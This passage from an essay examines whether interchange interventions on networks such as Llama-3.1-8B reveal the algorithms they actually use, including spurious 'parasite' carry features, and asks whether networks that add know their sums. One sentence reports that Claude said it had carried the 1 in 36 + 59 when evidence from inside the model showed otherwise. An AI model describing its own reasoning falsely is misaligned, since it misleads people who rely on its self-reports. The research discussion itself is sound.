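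Rotations also become more flexible as the number of activations grows. A rotation of 16 activations has 120 adjustable angles, while a rotation of 4,096 activations, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, has more than 8 million. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for.

It seems better to measure how complicated a map has to be than to set a fixed limit on its complexity. In both of Sutter and colleagues' tasks, simpler maps began to work as training progressed. So something in the networks changed as they learned, although the most complicated maps did not reveal it on the language task. Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, or for an algorithm the network probably doesn't use. If the search succeeds in either case, its success on the trained network means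 little. Neither method settles how simple a map must be, and researchers who train classifiers to read networks' internal states have argued about the same question for years without resolving it.

### Using the network's own parts

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that a map is more useful if it relies on parts that are "native" to the way the system works. This is vague, but one possible test comes from Sutter and colleagues' proof, where mixed states such as (88, 17) stand for activations that no ordinary input produces.

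By contrast, interchange interventions on the hand-built pairs network put it in states that ordinary inputs also produce. Copying the first comparison from 0, 1, 0, 0 into the run on 1, 1, 1, 0 sets the first hidden layer to 0, 1, 1, 0. The input 0, 1, 1, 0 produces exactly the same activations. Similarly, if a network really adds the first two of three numbers, putting a partial sum of 9 into the run on 1 + 3 + 5 should leave it in much the same state as a run on 4 + 5 + 5.

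This test catches the original construction, but someone could get around it by choosing activations for (88, 17) that are extremely close to those for 4 + 5 + 5, which also lead to 14. The memorising network would then appear to pass. The test can also be too strict. It would rule out moving a number on only one of a modular network's circles, although that experiment would be good evidence about how the network adds. Interventions that lead to familiar states therefore count in favour of a map, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine match.

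### Predicting answers to new questions

A better test is whether a map still works on questions that weren't used to find it. Sutter and colleagues found that their complicated maps for the language task worked on new sentences, but did badly when the names in them had not appeared in training. The theorem still guarantees that a perfect map exists for all the names, but that map has to contain the right response to every combination, and nobody could discover it from a limited sample.

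Geiger, Harding and Icard also emphasise prediction. If a child uses the three-gate algorithm to compare pairs of shapes and faces, we should expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. The best evidence that something similar holds for language models comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a question correctly after they changed something that should not matter.

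In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, a model has to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits. The algorithm compares the price with each limit and combines the results. Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find these comparisons in the model's internal state on ordinary questions. For a new question, they copied the result of each comparison into runs on several questions that the model was known to answer correctly. If the outputs changed as the algorithm predicted, they took this as a sign that the model had answered the new question correctly.

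They compared this method with the model's own confidence and with a classifier trained to recognise right answers from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Ordinary price questions | After a change of currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the comparisons | 0.907 | 0.856 |
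| Trained classifier | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |

The classifier did best on familiar questions but was little better than guessing after the change. The causal method's predictions worsened much less. Across five tasks with two changes each, the causal method gave the best predictions in eight of the ten cases. Some of the other changes were larger, such as translating the names in the mango task into another language.

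This is good evidence that variables found by intervention are informative about questions outside the original sample. It is less direct evidence about alignment maps in general, because Huang and colleagues used only linear maps and did not check whether more complicated ones would predict worse. They were also predicting whether the model's answers were right, which does not by itself show that it used the algorithm.

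High interchange-intervention accuracy did not guarantee good predictions, either. The two usually rose together, but once the accuracy was close to 100%, further increases did not improve the predictions. Some states in early layers had strong effects on the output but were poor predictors of whether the answer was right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. For example, when Llama named the wrong month in the month questions, it had often computed the right sum.

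The second clause of the implementation condition therefore needs a limit on alignment maps. A map should count only if researchers could fit it using some of the questions and then use it to predict the effects of interventions on the others. This excludes the map for the memorising network, because the network's codes are arbitrary. Knowing that 17 stands for 1 + 3 + 5 and 88 for 4 + 5 + 6 doesn't help researchers work out what 52 stands for, so a map fitted to half of the questions would not predict the effects of interventions on the other half.

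## A carry digit that interventions find and the model does not use

Anyone who adds 27 and 64 by the schoolbook method carries a 1 into the tens column. In *Parasite Features*, Denis Sutter, Qing Yao and colleagues looked for such a carry in Llama-3.1-8B. Interchange interventions seemed to find one, and the alignment map also worked on sums not used in the search. But Llama almost certainly does not use what the map found. So a map that correctly predicts the effects of interventions on new questions may still be wrong about how a network reaches its answers.

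### The search for a carry

The hypothesis comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of tests for methods that locate variables inside models. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and records whether the ones digits sum to more than 9. If they do, it adds 1 to the tens.

The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry, and 18 + 11 does not. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 leaves the algorithm with 2 + 6 = 8 tens and a 1 in the ones place, so it outputs 81 instead of 91. Copying the carry from 27 + 64 into 18 + 11 changes the output from 29 to 39. If Llama runs this algorithm, copying some part of its internal state between the two sums should have the same effects.

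Llama gets about 99% of two-digit sums right, but when researchers searched its state using rotations, they found no part that behaved like a carry. They then tried a slightly more flexible linear map, which rotates the whole state, takes two of the new coordinates, and stretches or squeezes the plane they form. One coordinate of the stretched plane stands for the carry. They trained this map on 34,400 pairs of sums and tested it on 1,000 others, where it changed the answers as predicted with high accuracy. It worked best at layer 20.

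Nothing about this result looks suspicious. The map is linear, has only a few more adjustable numbers than a rotation, and passes the test on new questions, which the memorising network's map failed.

### Two directions that have nothing to do with each other

To see what the map had found, the researchers moved the states of various sums to points all over the plane and recorded how the answers changed. In simplified numbers, sums with a carry lie near (1, −1) and sums without one lie near (−1, 1). For 27 + 64, the results look like this:

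| Change to the state | Position in the plane | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −1) | 91 |
| Copy the first coordinate from 18 + 11 | (−1, −1) | 81 |
| Copy both coordinates from 18 + 11 | (−1, 1) | 91 |

The last row shows the mistake. The state of 27 + 64 is now where sums without a carry normally lie, so if later layers read the carry from this plane, the answer should be 81, but it stays at 91. The answer changes only when the state is in the corners, where ordinary sums do not lie.

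The plane contains two directions at right angles. The first, from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), separates sums with a carry from sums without one, but moving a state along it does not change the answer. Moving a state along the second, from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), raises or lowers the answer by ten, but the two kinds of sum do not differ along it. Copying only the first coordinate moves the state along both directions. The map therefore converts a difference along the first direction into movement along the second, a connection absent from Llama's own computation. The researchers call this a parasite feature.

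The result was different for a variable that a model does use, which is whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. When they trained the same kind of map on this variable, each subject already lay in the region that produces verbs of the matching number.

The researchers also trained maps to make the carry change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9, and each map worked at least 96.6% of the time. With the map for 7, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should turn 91 into 84. Nobody thinks that Llama subtracts 7 when there is nothing to carry, so passing the test for ten is very weak evidence that Llama carries.

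Finally, they removed the plane from Llama's state and let the calculation continue. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% when they removed random planes. The drop is a little larger than random removals usually cause, but it is about three sums in a thousand. The ones digits add up to more than 9 in 45% of cases, so if Llama had relied on this carry, removing it should have caused far more errors.

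The researchers point out a known weakness in the removal result, which is that later parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part. But compensation would not explain why the answer stays at 91 in the last row of the table, or why a shift of 7 works as well as a shift of 10.

These results don't rule out a carry in Llama. The model might store one in a form that no linear map can find, or use one before layer 20, since Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to layer 18. But their account of that addition, which involves circles of different periods, has no separate carrying step.

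### When a false match has to exist

*Parasite Features* also proves that false matches of this kind are bound to exist under three conditions:

1. One direction steers the output. States far enough along it in one direction produce the output that the algorithm gives for "carry", and states far enough the other way produce the output for "no carry".
2. Another direction, not parallel to the first, separates the inputs. All those with a carry lie beyond a threshold on one side, and all those without lie beyond a threshold on the other.
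3. Inputs of the same kind lie close together along the separating direction, compared with how far ordinary states are from the point where the output switches.

Some invertible linear map then makes the network pass every interchange intervention for the algorithm. The theorem does not require the network to connect the two directions.

The third condition is needed because the map multiplies the difference between two runs along the separating direction and adds the result along the steering direction. Suppose the output switches only if this push is at least 3. Suppose also that sums with a carry lie between 0.9 and 1.1 along the separating direction, and sums without one between −1.1 and −0.9. Two sums of different kinds then differ by at least 1.8, and two of the same kind by at most 0.2. If the map multiplies these differences by 5, the push is at least 9 for sums of different kinds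 and at most 1 for sums of the same kind, so the output switches exactly when the algorithm's output would. If sums of the same kind differed as much as sums of different kinds, no multiplier would work.

A rotation cannot multiply differences like this because it has to read and write along the same direction. If the direction to be read is at right angles to the direction to be written, a rotation can turn at most half of a difference into a push. In the example that is at most 1.1, too little to switch anything. A second theorem shows that rotations can also produce false matches, but only if the two kinds of input lie much further apart. This may be why rotations failed to find a carry in Llama.

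Allowing only rotations does not fully solve the problem. The researchers invented an absurd grammar rule that gives sentences about men singular verbs and sentences about women plural ones, so "the woman next to the counter" should continue with "are". In GPT-2 Medium, rotations matched this rule about as well as the more flexible maps did.

### An earlier dispute about illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a closely related problem, which they called an interpretability illusion. Their simplest example is a network with one input, x, and three hidden units. The first and third units copy x, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x, and the first unit has no effect on it.

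Suppose x is 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run. Copying the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But copying the component along the direction halfway between the first and second units has the same effect. The hidden units become 3, 2 and 1, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The intervention uses a difference in the first unit, which the output ignores, to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

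Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. In one block of hidden units, distributed alignment search found a direction that seemed to record which name came first. Copying it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they left out the part of the direction that later layers ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%, and copying the whole block slightly strengthened the preference. The search could find an effective direction even after they had replaced the block's weights with random numbers.

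They also found a direction that passed these checks. It lay in the model's main stream, to which every block adds its output, and copying it usually made the model choose the wrong name. Copying it without the part that the relevant later components ignore had nearly the same effect. The components that earlier research had identified as the source of this information also wrote to that direction.

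Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". A network's states naturally vary in ways that don't affect later layers, so they see nothing wrong with a direction that includes some of this variation. They showed that even the third unit in the small network, the genuine route from input to output, fails the check. Once the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output is removed, copying the rest raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. The same calculation for the illusory direction gives 2.6, so the illusory direction does better on the check than the genuine one. If we first stretch what is left of each direction back to full length, both give 5 and the check doesn't distinguish them.

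Wu and colleagues also point out that the direction in GPT-2's hidden block changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. This is a fair reply for GPT-2 but not for Llama's carry, where the accuracy was high. The objection to the carry also does not depend on variation that later layers ignore. The direction that separates the two kinds of sum may well do something useful elsewhere in Llama, but the map connects it to a shift of ten, and that connection is absent in Llama.

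### A network that must use a carry

The carry hypothesis has better support in a much simpler network. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) trained a recurrent network to add two four-digit binary numbers. The network reads one pair of digits at a time, from the right, and passes a state of 16 numbers from each step to the next. It gets all 256 possible sums right.

Chang and colleagues used distributed alignment search to locate the three carries between digits, with an average interchange-intervention accuracy of 99.1%. Their own faster method, which compares the effects of interventions without training a rotation, reached 93.6%. They scored swaps that should change a carry separately from swaps that should leave it unchanged and weighted both equally, because a method that found nothing could otherwise score well on the second kind.

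Here we can tell without intervening that the network uses information about carries. Suppose two sums differ only in their last digits, which are 1 and 1 in one sum and 1 and 0 in the other. Only the first needs a carry, so the next digit of the answer differs between them. When the network computes that digit, its only information about the last pair is in the state it has passed on. Since it gets both sums right, that state must differ between the two sums, and the next step must use the difference.

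This argument applies to the state as a whole, however, and does not show that the network uses the particular directions the search picked out. Chang and colleagues did not test what happens when those directions are missing. They also say that high accuracy alone does not establish an exact match. The network certainly uses a carry and probably uses the one they located, but nobody has yet demonstrated the latter. For Llama, it is doubtful even that the network uses a carry, because its state may already contain the finished sum by layer 20. Later layers could then read off the tens digit without using a carry.

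### A right answer with the wrong explanation

Llama's answer to 27 + 64 is correct, so a researcher who stopped after the interchange interventions would be wrong only about why it is correct, and the high score would seem to support the mistake. Claude made a similar mistake when it said that it had carried the 1 in 36 + 59, but in that case evidence from inside the model exposed the false account, whereas the interventions on Llama produced one.

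As with Claude, a false account of the method does not prevent Llama from knowing the sum. If Llama reaches 91 by another method that is correct for two-digit sums, the answer still meets the implementation condition.

But the researcher may then be in the same position as Gettier's Smith. They have good evidence for their true belief that Llama used a correct algorithm, but the evidence is about a carry that had nothing to do with the answer, just as Smith's evidence was about a Ford that had nothing to do with Brown's being in Barcelona. So they do not know that the condition holds, even though it does.

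The part of the condition at issue is the third clause, that the answer results from carrying out the algorithm. Interchange interventions show what a variable can do when somebody changes it. To apply the clause, researchers also need evidence that the variable does this work when nobody interferes. Several checks help, and each rules out a different mistake:

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
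| Test the map on new examples, and score swaps that should change the variable separately | A map that fits only its training examples, or a score inflated by swaps that should change nothing |
| Repeat the search for an absurd rule, or on a network with random weights | A search so flexible that its success means nothing |
| Move states around the whole plane, including to where the other kind of input lies | An effect that depends on joining two unrelated directions |
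| Remove the variable, and compare the damage with that from random removals | A variable that can control the answer but that the model does not need |
| Find out which earlier parts write to the variable and which later parts read it | A route to the output that exists only during the intervention |

The removal check needs the most care because it can mislead in two ways. Compensation can hide the effect of removing a variable that the model uses. A parasite feature can also seem necessary if the model uses its steering direction for something else. Under the absurd rule about men and women, for instance, the map uses the direction that controls whether verbs are singular or plural. Removing that direction could damage the model's grammar, but this would not show that the model chooses verbs by gender.

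It therefore matters which answers are wrong, as well as how many. If Llama did not use a carry, it could not distinguish 27 + 64 from a sum that needs no carry. Its wrong answers should then be off by exactly ten, and the errors should depend on whether the ones digits add up to more than 9.

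## A correct algorithm acquired by luck

Even if we knew exactly which algorithm a network runs, we could still ask how it came to run it. Take four small networks that each give the right answer to every sum modulo 31, of which there are 961 (31 × 31):

- **Random:** an engineer filled the network with random weights and, by an enormous coincidence, they add.
- **Badly taught:** the network learned from a faulty calculator that happened to be right about every pair in the training data.
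- **Well taught:** the network learned from correct answers in the ordinary way.
- **Memorising:** the network stores a correct table of all 961 answers, much as a child learns times tables.

The first three networks use waves to add, like the modular networks described earlier, and the memorising network looks up its answers. All four meet the implementation condition as it stands, since looking up answers in a correct table is a correct algorithm. If some of them still lack knowledge, the condition needs a further requirement about where the algorithm came from.

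### Lucky to have a method, or lucky to be right

Peter Unger proposed in 1968 that a person knows something if and only if it is "not at all accidental" that they are right about it. *Getting It Right By Accident* expresses some doubt about whether this condition is sufficient for knowledge, but none about whether it is necessary. Unger also recognized that luck often doesn't prevent knowledge. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, somebody shoots a woman in the head, and the bullet narrowly misses every part of the brain that she needs for thinking. She is lucky to be able to know anything, but she can certainly know that somebody shot her.

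In 1992, Mylan Engel drew a more general distinction between being lucky to have evidence and being lucky to be right given that evidence. In his example, a bank robber's mask slips and the teller sees that he is the president of the bank. She is lucky to have that evidence, but given what she saw, she isn't right by accident, so she knows who the robber is. Gettier's Smith had ordinary evidence about Jones's Ford, and given that evidence he was right only by luck.

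If we replace "evidence" with "method" in Engel's account, the random network resembles the teller. It is lucky to have weights that add, but given those weights it is no accident that it answers 5 to 2 + 3. Hamid Vahid objected in 2001 that people also lack knowledge when their belief could easily have been unjustified. The random network could very easily have had weights that don't add, so by Vahid's standard it lacks knowledge. But so does the teller, because she would have seen nothing if she had kept her eyes on the cash drawer.

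But the comparison is imperfect, because the random network had no working abilities before the coincidence. The woman's ability to think had developed normally, and the teller's eyesight was fine all along.

### Weights that happen to add

Reliabilists have had to account for reliable processes that arise by accident. Greco (2010), in *The problem of strange and fleeting processes*, describes a brain lesion that reliably makes its victim believe that she has a brain lesion, and thinks it wrong to say that she knows it. The lesion's main fault seems to be in how it works, since it can produce only one belief, like the machine stuck on "valid". The case therefore may not count against the random network.

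Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp has a thermometer in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Surgeons implanted it without telling him, and many philosophers doubt that he knows the temperature, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* explains. But presumably somebody built the device to do this, so its accuracy is no accident. The problem seems to be that he trusts these beliefs without any idea where they come from. If that objection applies to networks at all, it applies to the well-taught network too.

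Laurence BonJour's example of Norman, who is reliably clairvoyant but has no reason to think he is, comes closer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Jack Lyons thinks readers find Norman's beliefs unjustified because they assume he got the power from something like an encounter with radioactive waste. For Lyons, a belief that does not rest on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints. The well-taught network meets this requirement fairly well. The random network doesn't, but neither does a pocket calculator or the hand-built pairs network. To apply the requirement to machines, we would have to count design as well as learning.

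Learning and design both tend to weed out networks that can't add, but a single random draw does not. Suppose the engineer repeatedly draws random weights, tests each network on all 961 sums and throws away the failures. This would take a very long time, because a machine that picked every answer at random would get them all right about once in 10¹⁴³³ tries. The network she keeps might have the same weights as the original random network. But it is no longer a coincidence that the network she uses can add, because she would have thrown away one that couldn't.

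This clearly matters to the engineer. If she had trusted the first draw without testing it, she would have been like someone who trusts opinions produced by a pill. It is much less clear that this matters to the network's own answers, because the network she kept works them out in exactly the same way.

### A faulty teacher

Suppose the two taught networks start with the same weights and the same training pairs. The faulty calculator was right about all of those pairs, so the labels (the answers that training aims at) are also the same. Every step of training is then the same, and the finished networks are identical. If only one of them has knowledge, the difference must lie in the answers the calculator would have given for other pairs.

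How much this luck matters depends on the fault. Suppose the calculator is wrong about ten of the 961 pairs, scattered at random, and training uses 60% of the pairs. All ten would fall outside the training data only about once in 10,000 tries, so the badly taught network was very lucky to be trained only on correct answers. But it may not have needed that luck. When Wang and colleagues replaced the answers to a tenth of their training pairs with random ones, a network with moderate weight decay ignored the random answers and got nearly all the unseen pairs right. If the badly taught network would have learned to add anyway, the fault gives little reason to call its answers unsafe. The network is even right about the ten sums that the calculator gets wrong, so it isn't just repeating the calculator's answers.

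If the calculator's fault had been worse, the network could easily have learned something useless. Swaroop's networks were trained on pairs of which 30% had wrong answers, and they almost never answered unseen ones correctly. If the calculator was that bad and its mistakes stayed out of the data by luck, the case that the network has knowledge depends on the comparison with the bank teller. That comparison seems fair if the calculator worked out the sampled sums properly, because its answers were then good evidence that happened to be available. If the calculator displayed random numbers and was right 577 times in a row, the labels were no evidence at all, and the badly taught network is hardly different from the random one.

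### A memorised table

A child who has memorised that 7 × 8 = 56 knows it, even if she cannot work it out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman's later theory makes justification depend on a belief's history, so people can still be justified in believing a fact about Lincoln after forgetting where they read it. The memorising network can therefore know its answers too, provided its table came from a reliable source.

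Suppose somebody filled the table with random numbers and they all happened to be right. Alston, in *Goldman on Epistemic Justification*, holds that a mechanism for forming beliefs needs only to turn inputs into outputs reliably, whatever goes on inside it. Alston means reliability over a long and varied range of cases, not just the ones that actually come up. The lucky table passes even this test, and its answers are also safe, because every entry is right and none of them changes. Yet the table contains only 961 lucky guesses, and writing down a guess doesn't turn it into knowledge.

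The third clause of the implementation condition requires the answer to result from carrying out a correct algorithm. This requirement should cover the whole process that determined the answer, and if it does, the condition can exclude the lucky table. An adding network computes 2 + 3 when asked. A table's answer was determined when the entry was made, and looking it up only retrieves it. Whether a table meets the condition therefore depends on how its entries were produced.

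By this standard, the random network does better than the lucky table, but it still depends partly on luck. An adding network stores the position of each number on each circle, and in the random network those positions are right by chance. Each number's position helps to settle the 61 sums in which that number appears, whereas a table entry settles only one. The random network therefore relies on far fewer coincidences, and the rest follows from trigonometry. But this is only a difference of degree, and it is hard to say how few coincidences are few enough.

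Greco (2004), in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief*, suggests that when we say someone knows something, we give them credit for getting it right. The random network's algorithm deserves some of the credit for the answer 5, since a different algorithm would have got it wrong, but nobody and nothing deserves credit for the algorithm itself. We would still call the random network's answers knowledge of a sort, though with less confidence than for the well-taught network.

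### The labels and the sums

Goldman's common-cause pattern only partly fits the well-taught network. A program produced the labels, the labels shaped the weights, and the weights produce the answer 5, so the program is a cause of the answer. But the program does not also cause 2 + 3 to be 5, as the friend's intention caused her trip downtown.

The program does cause the labels. It also labels the pairs that researchers usually keep out of training and use for testing. The network's answer to a test pair and that pair's label in the test file therefore have a common cause, as Goldman requires. So his theory could explain how the network knows what the test file contains. It is a further fact that the file contains the correct sums, and that depends on the program's algorithm being correct. Clarke-Doane points out that anyone who asks for a common cause of mathematical truths and beliefs is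 again assuming a causal condition on knowledge.

### Whether arithmetic explains the training

Mark Steiner argued in 1973 that mathematical facts are part of the explanation anyway. If people believe the axioms of number theory, something caused them to, and some theory, perhaps one nobody has thought of yet, explains how. Steiner says that this theory, like all others, will contain those axioms. Likewise, any full account of a network's training includes weighted totals, errors and small adjustments, so it depends on the fact that 2 + 3 = 5.

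Field hopes to show that science can do without mathematics, in which case the explanation would not need any. A simpler objection is that Steiner's argument works just as well for mistakes. The explanation of why one of Swaroop's networks gets a sum wrong relies on the same arithmetic, and therefore implies the right answer. If being part of the explanation were enough to link a fact to an answer, every answer would be linked to the fact, including lucky guesses and wrong answers.

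Perhaps the fact has to be part of the explanation, rather than just part of the background. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that evolution favoured people who took 2 + 3 to be 5 because anyone who took it to be 4 would have died out, and that they would have died out because 2 + 3 really is 5. Someone who took it to be 4 might see two wolves go into a cave and then three more, wait until four had come out, and walk in while one was still inside.

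However, this person dies because of a fact about wolves. Logicians can state that there were two wolves and three others, and therefore five, without mentioning numbers, using only words such as "some", "all" and "the same as". Clarke-Doane accepts that evolution favours beliefs of this kind, about people's surroundings, more clearly than it favours beliefs about numbers themselves. He thinks nobody has shown that Sinnott-Armstrong's kind of explanation is impossible in principle, although he denies that mathematical truths explain people's mathematical beliefs.

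Field doubts that appealing to the usefulness of mathematics helps much, because science applies only a small part of it. Clarke-Doane replies that we can infer much of the rest from the applied part, using the kind of inference that scientists use to support theories. Where we can't, he thinks we should suspend judgement. This dispute doesn't affect sums of small numbers, which people apply all the time. Clarke-Doane can also appeal to Modal Security, because if we couldn't explain our beliefs by the truths, that alone would not give us reason to doubt that the beliefs are safe and sensitive.

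Training resembles evolution in that it penalises wrong answers. If a network's weights give 4 for 2 + 3, training changes them. But it does so because the label is 5, and labels can be false, whereas two wolves and three other wolves can never make four. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) took networks that had learned to add modulo 31 and trained them further on labels that were all 7 too high, so that 2 + 3 became 12. The networks learned these labels, and another relabelling of the sums, between 2.3 and 6.6 times as fast as networks trained from scratch. If somebody had presented these labels as the correct sums, training would have settled on false answers just as readily.

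So training settled on addition because the labels matched the sums, not simply because the sums are true. That match depended on whoever or whatever produced the labels. Arithmetic does help to explain why learning some of the labels made the network right about the other pairs. The labels follow a rule that a few waves can capture with small weights, whereas a network can only memorise random labels. But this explanation would apply equally if every label were 7 too high.

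Joshua Schechter distinguishes the question of how people's mathematical thinking works so reliably from the question of how they came to think reliably. Clarke-Doane doubts that the second question helps. Evolution may have selected our ancestors for being reliable about arithmetic, or for some other feature that happens to make them reliable. To decide, we would have to work out what would have helped them if arithmetic had been different. With networks, we can change the training labels without changing arithmetic. Doing so shows that training selects for agreement with the labels, so it produces networks that are reliable about sums only if the labels are reliable too.

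### How easily training could have gone otherwise

Clarke-Doane suggests that human evolution may have made elementary mathematical beliefs inevitable, and therefore safe. Nobody can rerun human evolution to check, but researchers can easily repeat a network's training with a different seed, the number that determines its random starting weights.

Networks often learn different things in different training runs. The five networks of Nanda and colleagues used different frequencies. Sager and colleagues cite Zhong and colleagues, who found that changing the seed or settings could change the algorithm. They also cite Bilal Chughtai and colleagues, who found that the mathematical patterns a network learned on related tasks varied from run to run. This variation does not make the answers unsafe as long as every run ends with a method that gives correct sums.

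Sager and colleagues studied the effect of the learning rule, which works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights. Their main network had two hidden layers of 256 units and learned addition modulo 31 from 60% of the pairs. Under their standard rule, some units received much weaker correction signals than others, and weight decay shrank their weights until the units had little effect. In the main experiment, they rescaled the signals to be equally strong for every unit in the first hidden layer and kept the starting weights, data and other settings the same.

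They then measured how many units the network effectively used. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the sizes of the units' outgoing weights, the effective number of units is

(a₁ + a₂ + …)² / (a₁² + a₂² + …).

Four units of size 1 count as four, while two of size 1 and two of size 0 count as two. The results below are averages over several seeds.

| Learning rule | Effective number of units, out of 256 | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
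|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 154 | 99.8% |
| Standard, with equal signals | about 254 | 97.6% |
| Nero, which adjusts each unit's signal separately | about 252 | 98.5% |
| Seven other ways of adjusting the weights | about 120 to 157 | above 95% |
| Four rules that only memorised | not compared | near zero |

The networks that learned to add all used the same wave-based method, and none used the pizza version, though the number of units that did the adding depended on the training rule. For the standard and equalised networks, Sager and colleagues fitted a formula made of waves to the scores on the training pairs, and it gave the right answer for every unseen pair. The scores of two standard networks with different seeds still had a correlation of only about 0.45, and networks trained by different rules were about as similar.

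The four rules in the last row are more worrying. Two of them send error signals back through fixed random connections, one keeps only the direction of each adjustment, and one adds a constant sideways push. All four fitted the training pairs perfectly but were still wrong about nearly all the others after 15,000 passes through the data. Sager and colleagues think this is because these rules preserve weights that don't affect the training answers, which weight decay normally removes. A longer run might conceivably have helped, since one of the successful rules needed more than 12,000 passes.

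Whether this makes the well-taught network's answers unsafe depends on what we count as its method, as with Tom and his box of thermometers. If the method is to run the weights it has now, the failures of other training rules are irrelevant. If the method is to train with the standard rule for long enough, the results suggest the answers are safe, because that rule worked with every seed reported. If the method is to train by any rule until the network gets all its training pairs right, the answers are clearly unsafe. Even the standard rule could have produced a network that failed on unseen pairs if training had stopped at that point, since it fitted the training pairs after about 100 passes but took more than 1,200 to get 95% of the unseen ones right.

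The network's current weights seem the right choice for judging its own answers, because they compute the sum. But when a person is deciding whether to trust a network, how they chose it matters more. Testing it on unseen pairs helps a great deal, since any of the four memorising rules would have failed such a test immediately.

The learning rule also affects how easily a finished network could break. Sager and colleagues removed units one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy most. Accuracy fell below 50% after 23 removals in the standard network and after 61 in the one with equal signals. A fault in a few units is therefore less likely to stop the second network from adding correctly. But before any removals, it gets about nine of the 384 unseen pairs wrong, compared with about one for the standard network.

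## A new theorem whose proof is checked by machine

A network that adds can be running an algorithm that always gives the right answer, but mathematics as a whole has no such algorithm, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936. This is a problem for the implementation condition, because AI models now prove theorems in areas where nobody has a procedure that settles every question. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a question about waves that had been open since 1991. The next day they had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

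### Why no procedure settles everything

A modern form of Turing's argument shows that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, runs for ever if H outputs that D stops, and stops if H outputs that D runs for ever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. Whether a program stops is a mathematical question, so no algorithm can answer every mathematical question correctly.

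Some branches of mathematics have such procedures. The machine that sorts valid sentences from invalid ones follows one, and Alfred Tarski found another for elementary geometry. But no one has a procedure for the branch that studies waves, so it is hard to say which kind of question the local smoothing conjecture belongs to. If the kind includes only that question, a machine that only prints "true" is running a correct algorithm, but if it includes all of mathematics, no machine could meet the condition.

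We can avoid this by letting the machine leave questions unanswered. A program could go through every string of symbols, shortest first, and stop when it found a proof of the statement or of its negation. If the rules of proof are sound, this program never gives a wrong answer, though it may run forever. It would also be too slow to be practical, because with 100 symbols there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000, and serious proofs are much longer than that. OpenAI's models search far faster, but they make mistakes.

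For open-ended kinds of question, then, the first clause of the condition should require only that the algorithm never give a wrong answer. A machine that prints "true" for a single statement and nothing for any other can satisfy this clause. But if somebody chose the statement by guessing, the third clause still excludes the machine, because the guess is part of the whole process that determined the answer.

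### What OpenAI's models proved

A wave that starts spread around a sphere can converge on the centre and become very strong there. Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that extreme focusing is always brief, so a wave is much less concentrated at a typical moment than when it is most focused.

*OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture* (Wang, 2026) gives the exact statement. Mathematicians measure a wave's size by averaging its p-th power, and a larger p gives more weight to the peaks. To limit that size at a single moment in n dimensions, they need a starting wave that is smoother by (n − 1)(1/2 − 1/p) derivatives. If they average over an interval of time instead, the theorem reduces this requirement by almost 1/p, provided that p is at least 2n/(n − 1). In three dimensions with p = 4, the requirement falls from half a derivative to just over a quarter.

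Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang had already proved the two-dimensional case. OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension, and with it the Kakeya conjecture about how small a region can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. The Chinese news report *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) gives the dates of the proof and its Lean version.

### What the checker does

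Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe Lean's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel is the program that accepts or rejects each proof, regardless of who or what wrote it.

In Lean, a proof of "if A then B" is a rule that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When a longer proof uses this rule, the kernel checks that the rule's input is a proof of A. A proof about all whole numbers is likewise a rule that turns any number into a proof for that number. Some steps are calculations. Lean defines 5 as the result of adding 1 to 0 five times, and it defines 2 + 3 as one more than 2 + 2, so the kernel can check that 2 + 3 = 5 by unwinding both sides. Long proofs consist of many steps like these, starting from a few axioms. Lean's manual describes a placeholder for unfinished proofs that can "prove anything", so people have to check that a finished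 proof doesn't contain it.

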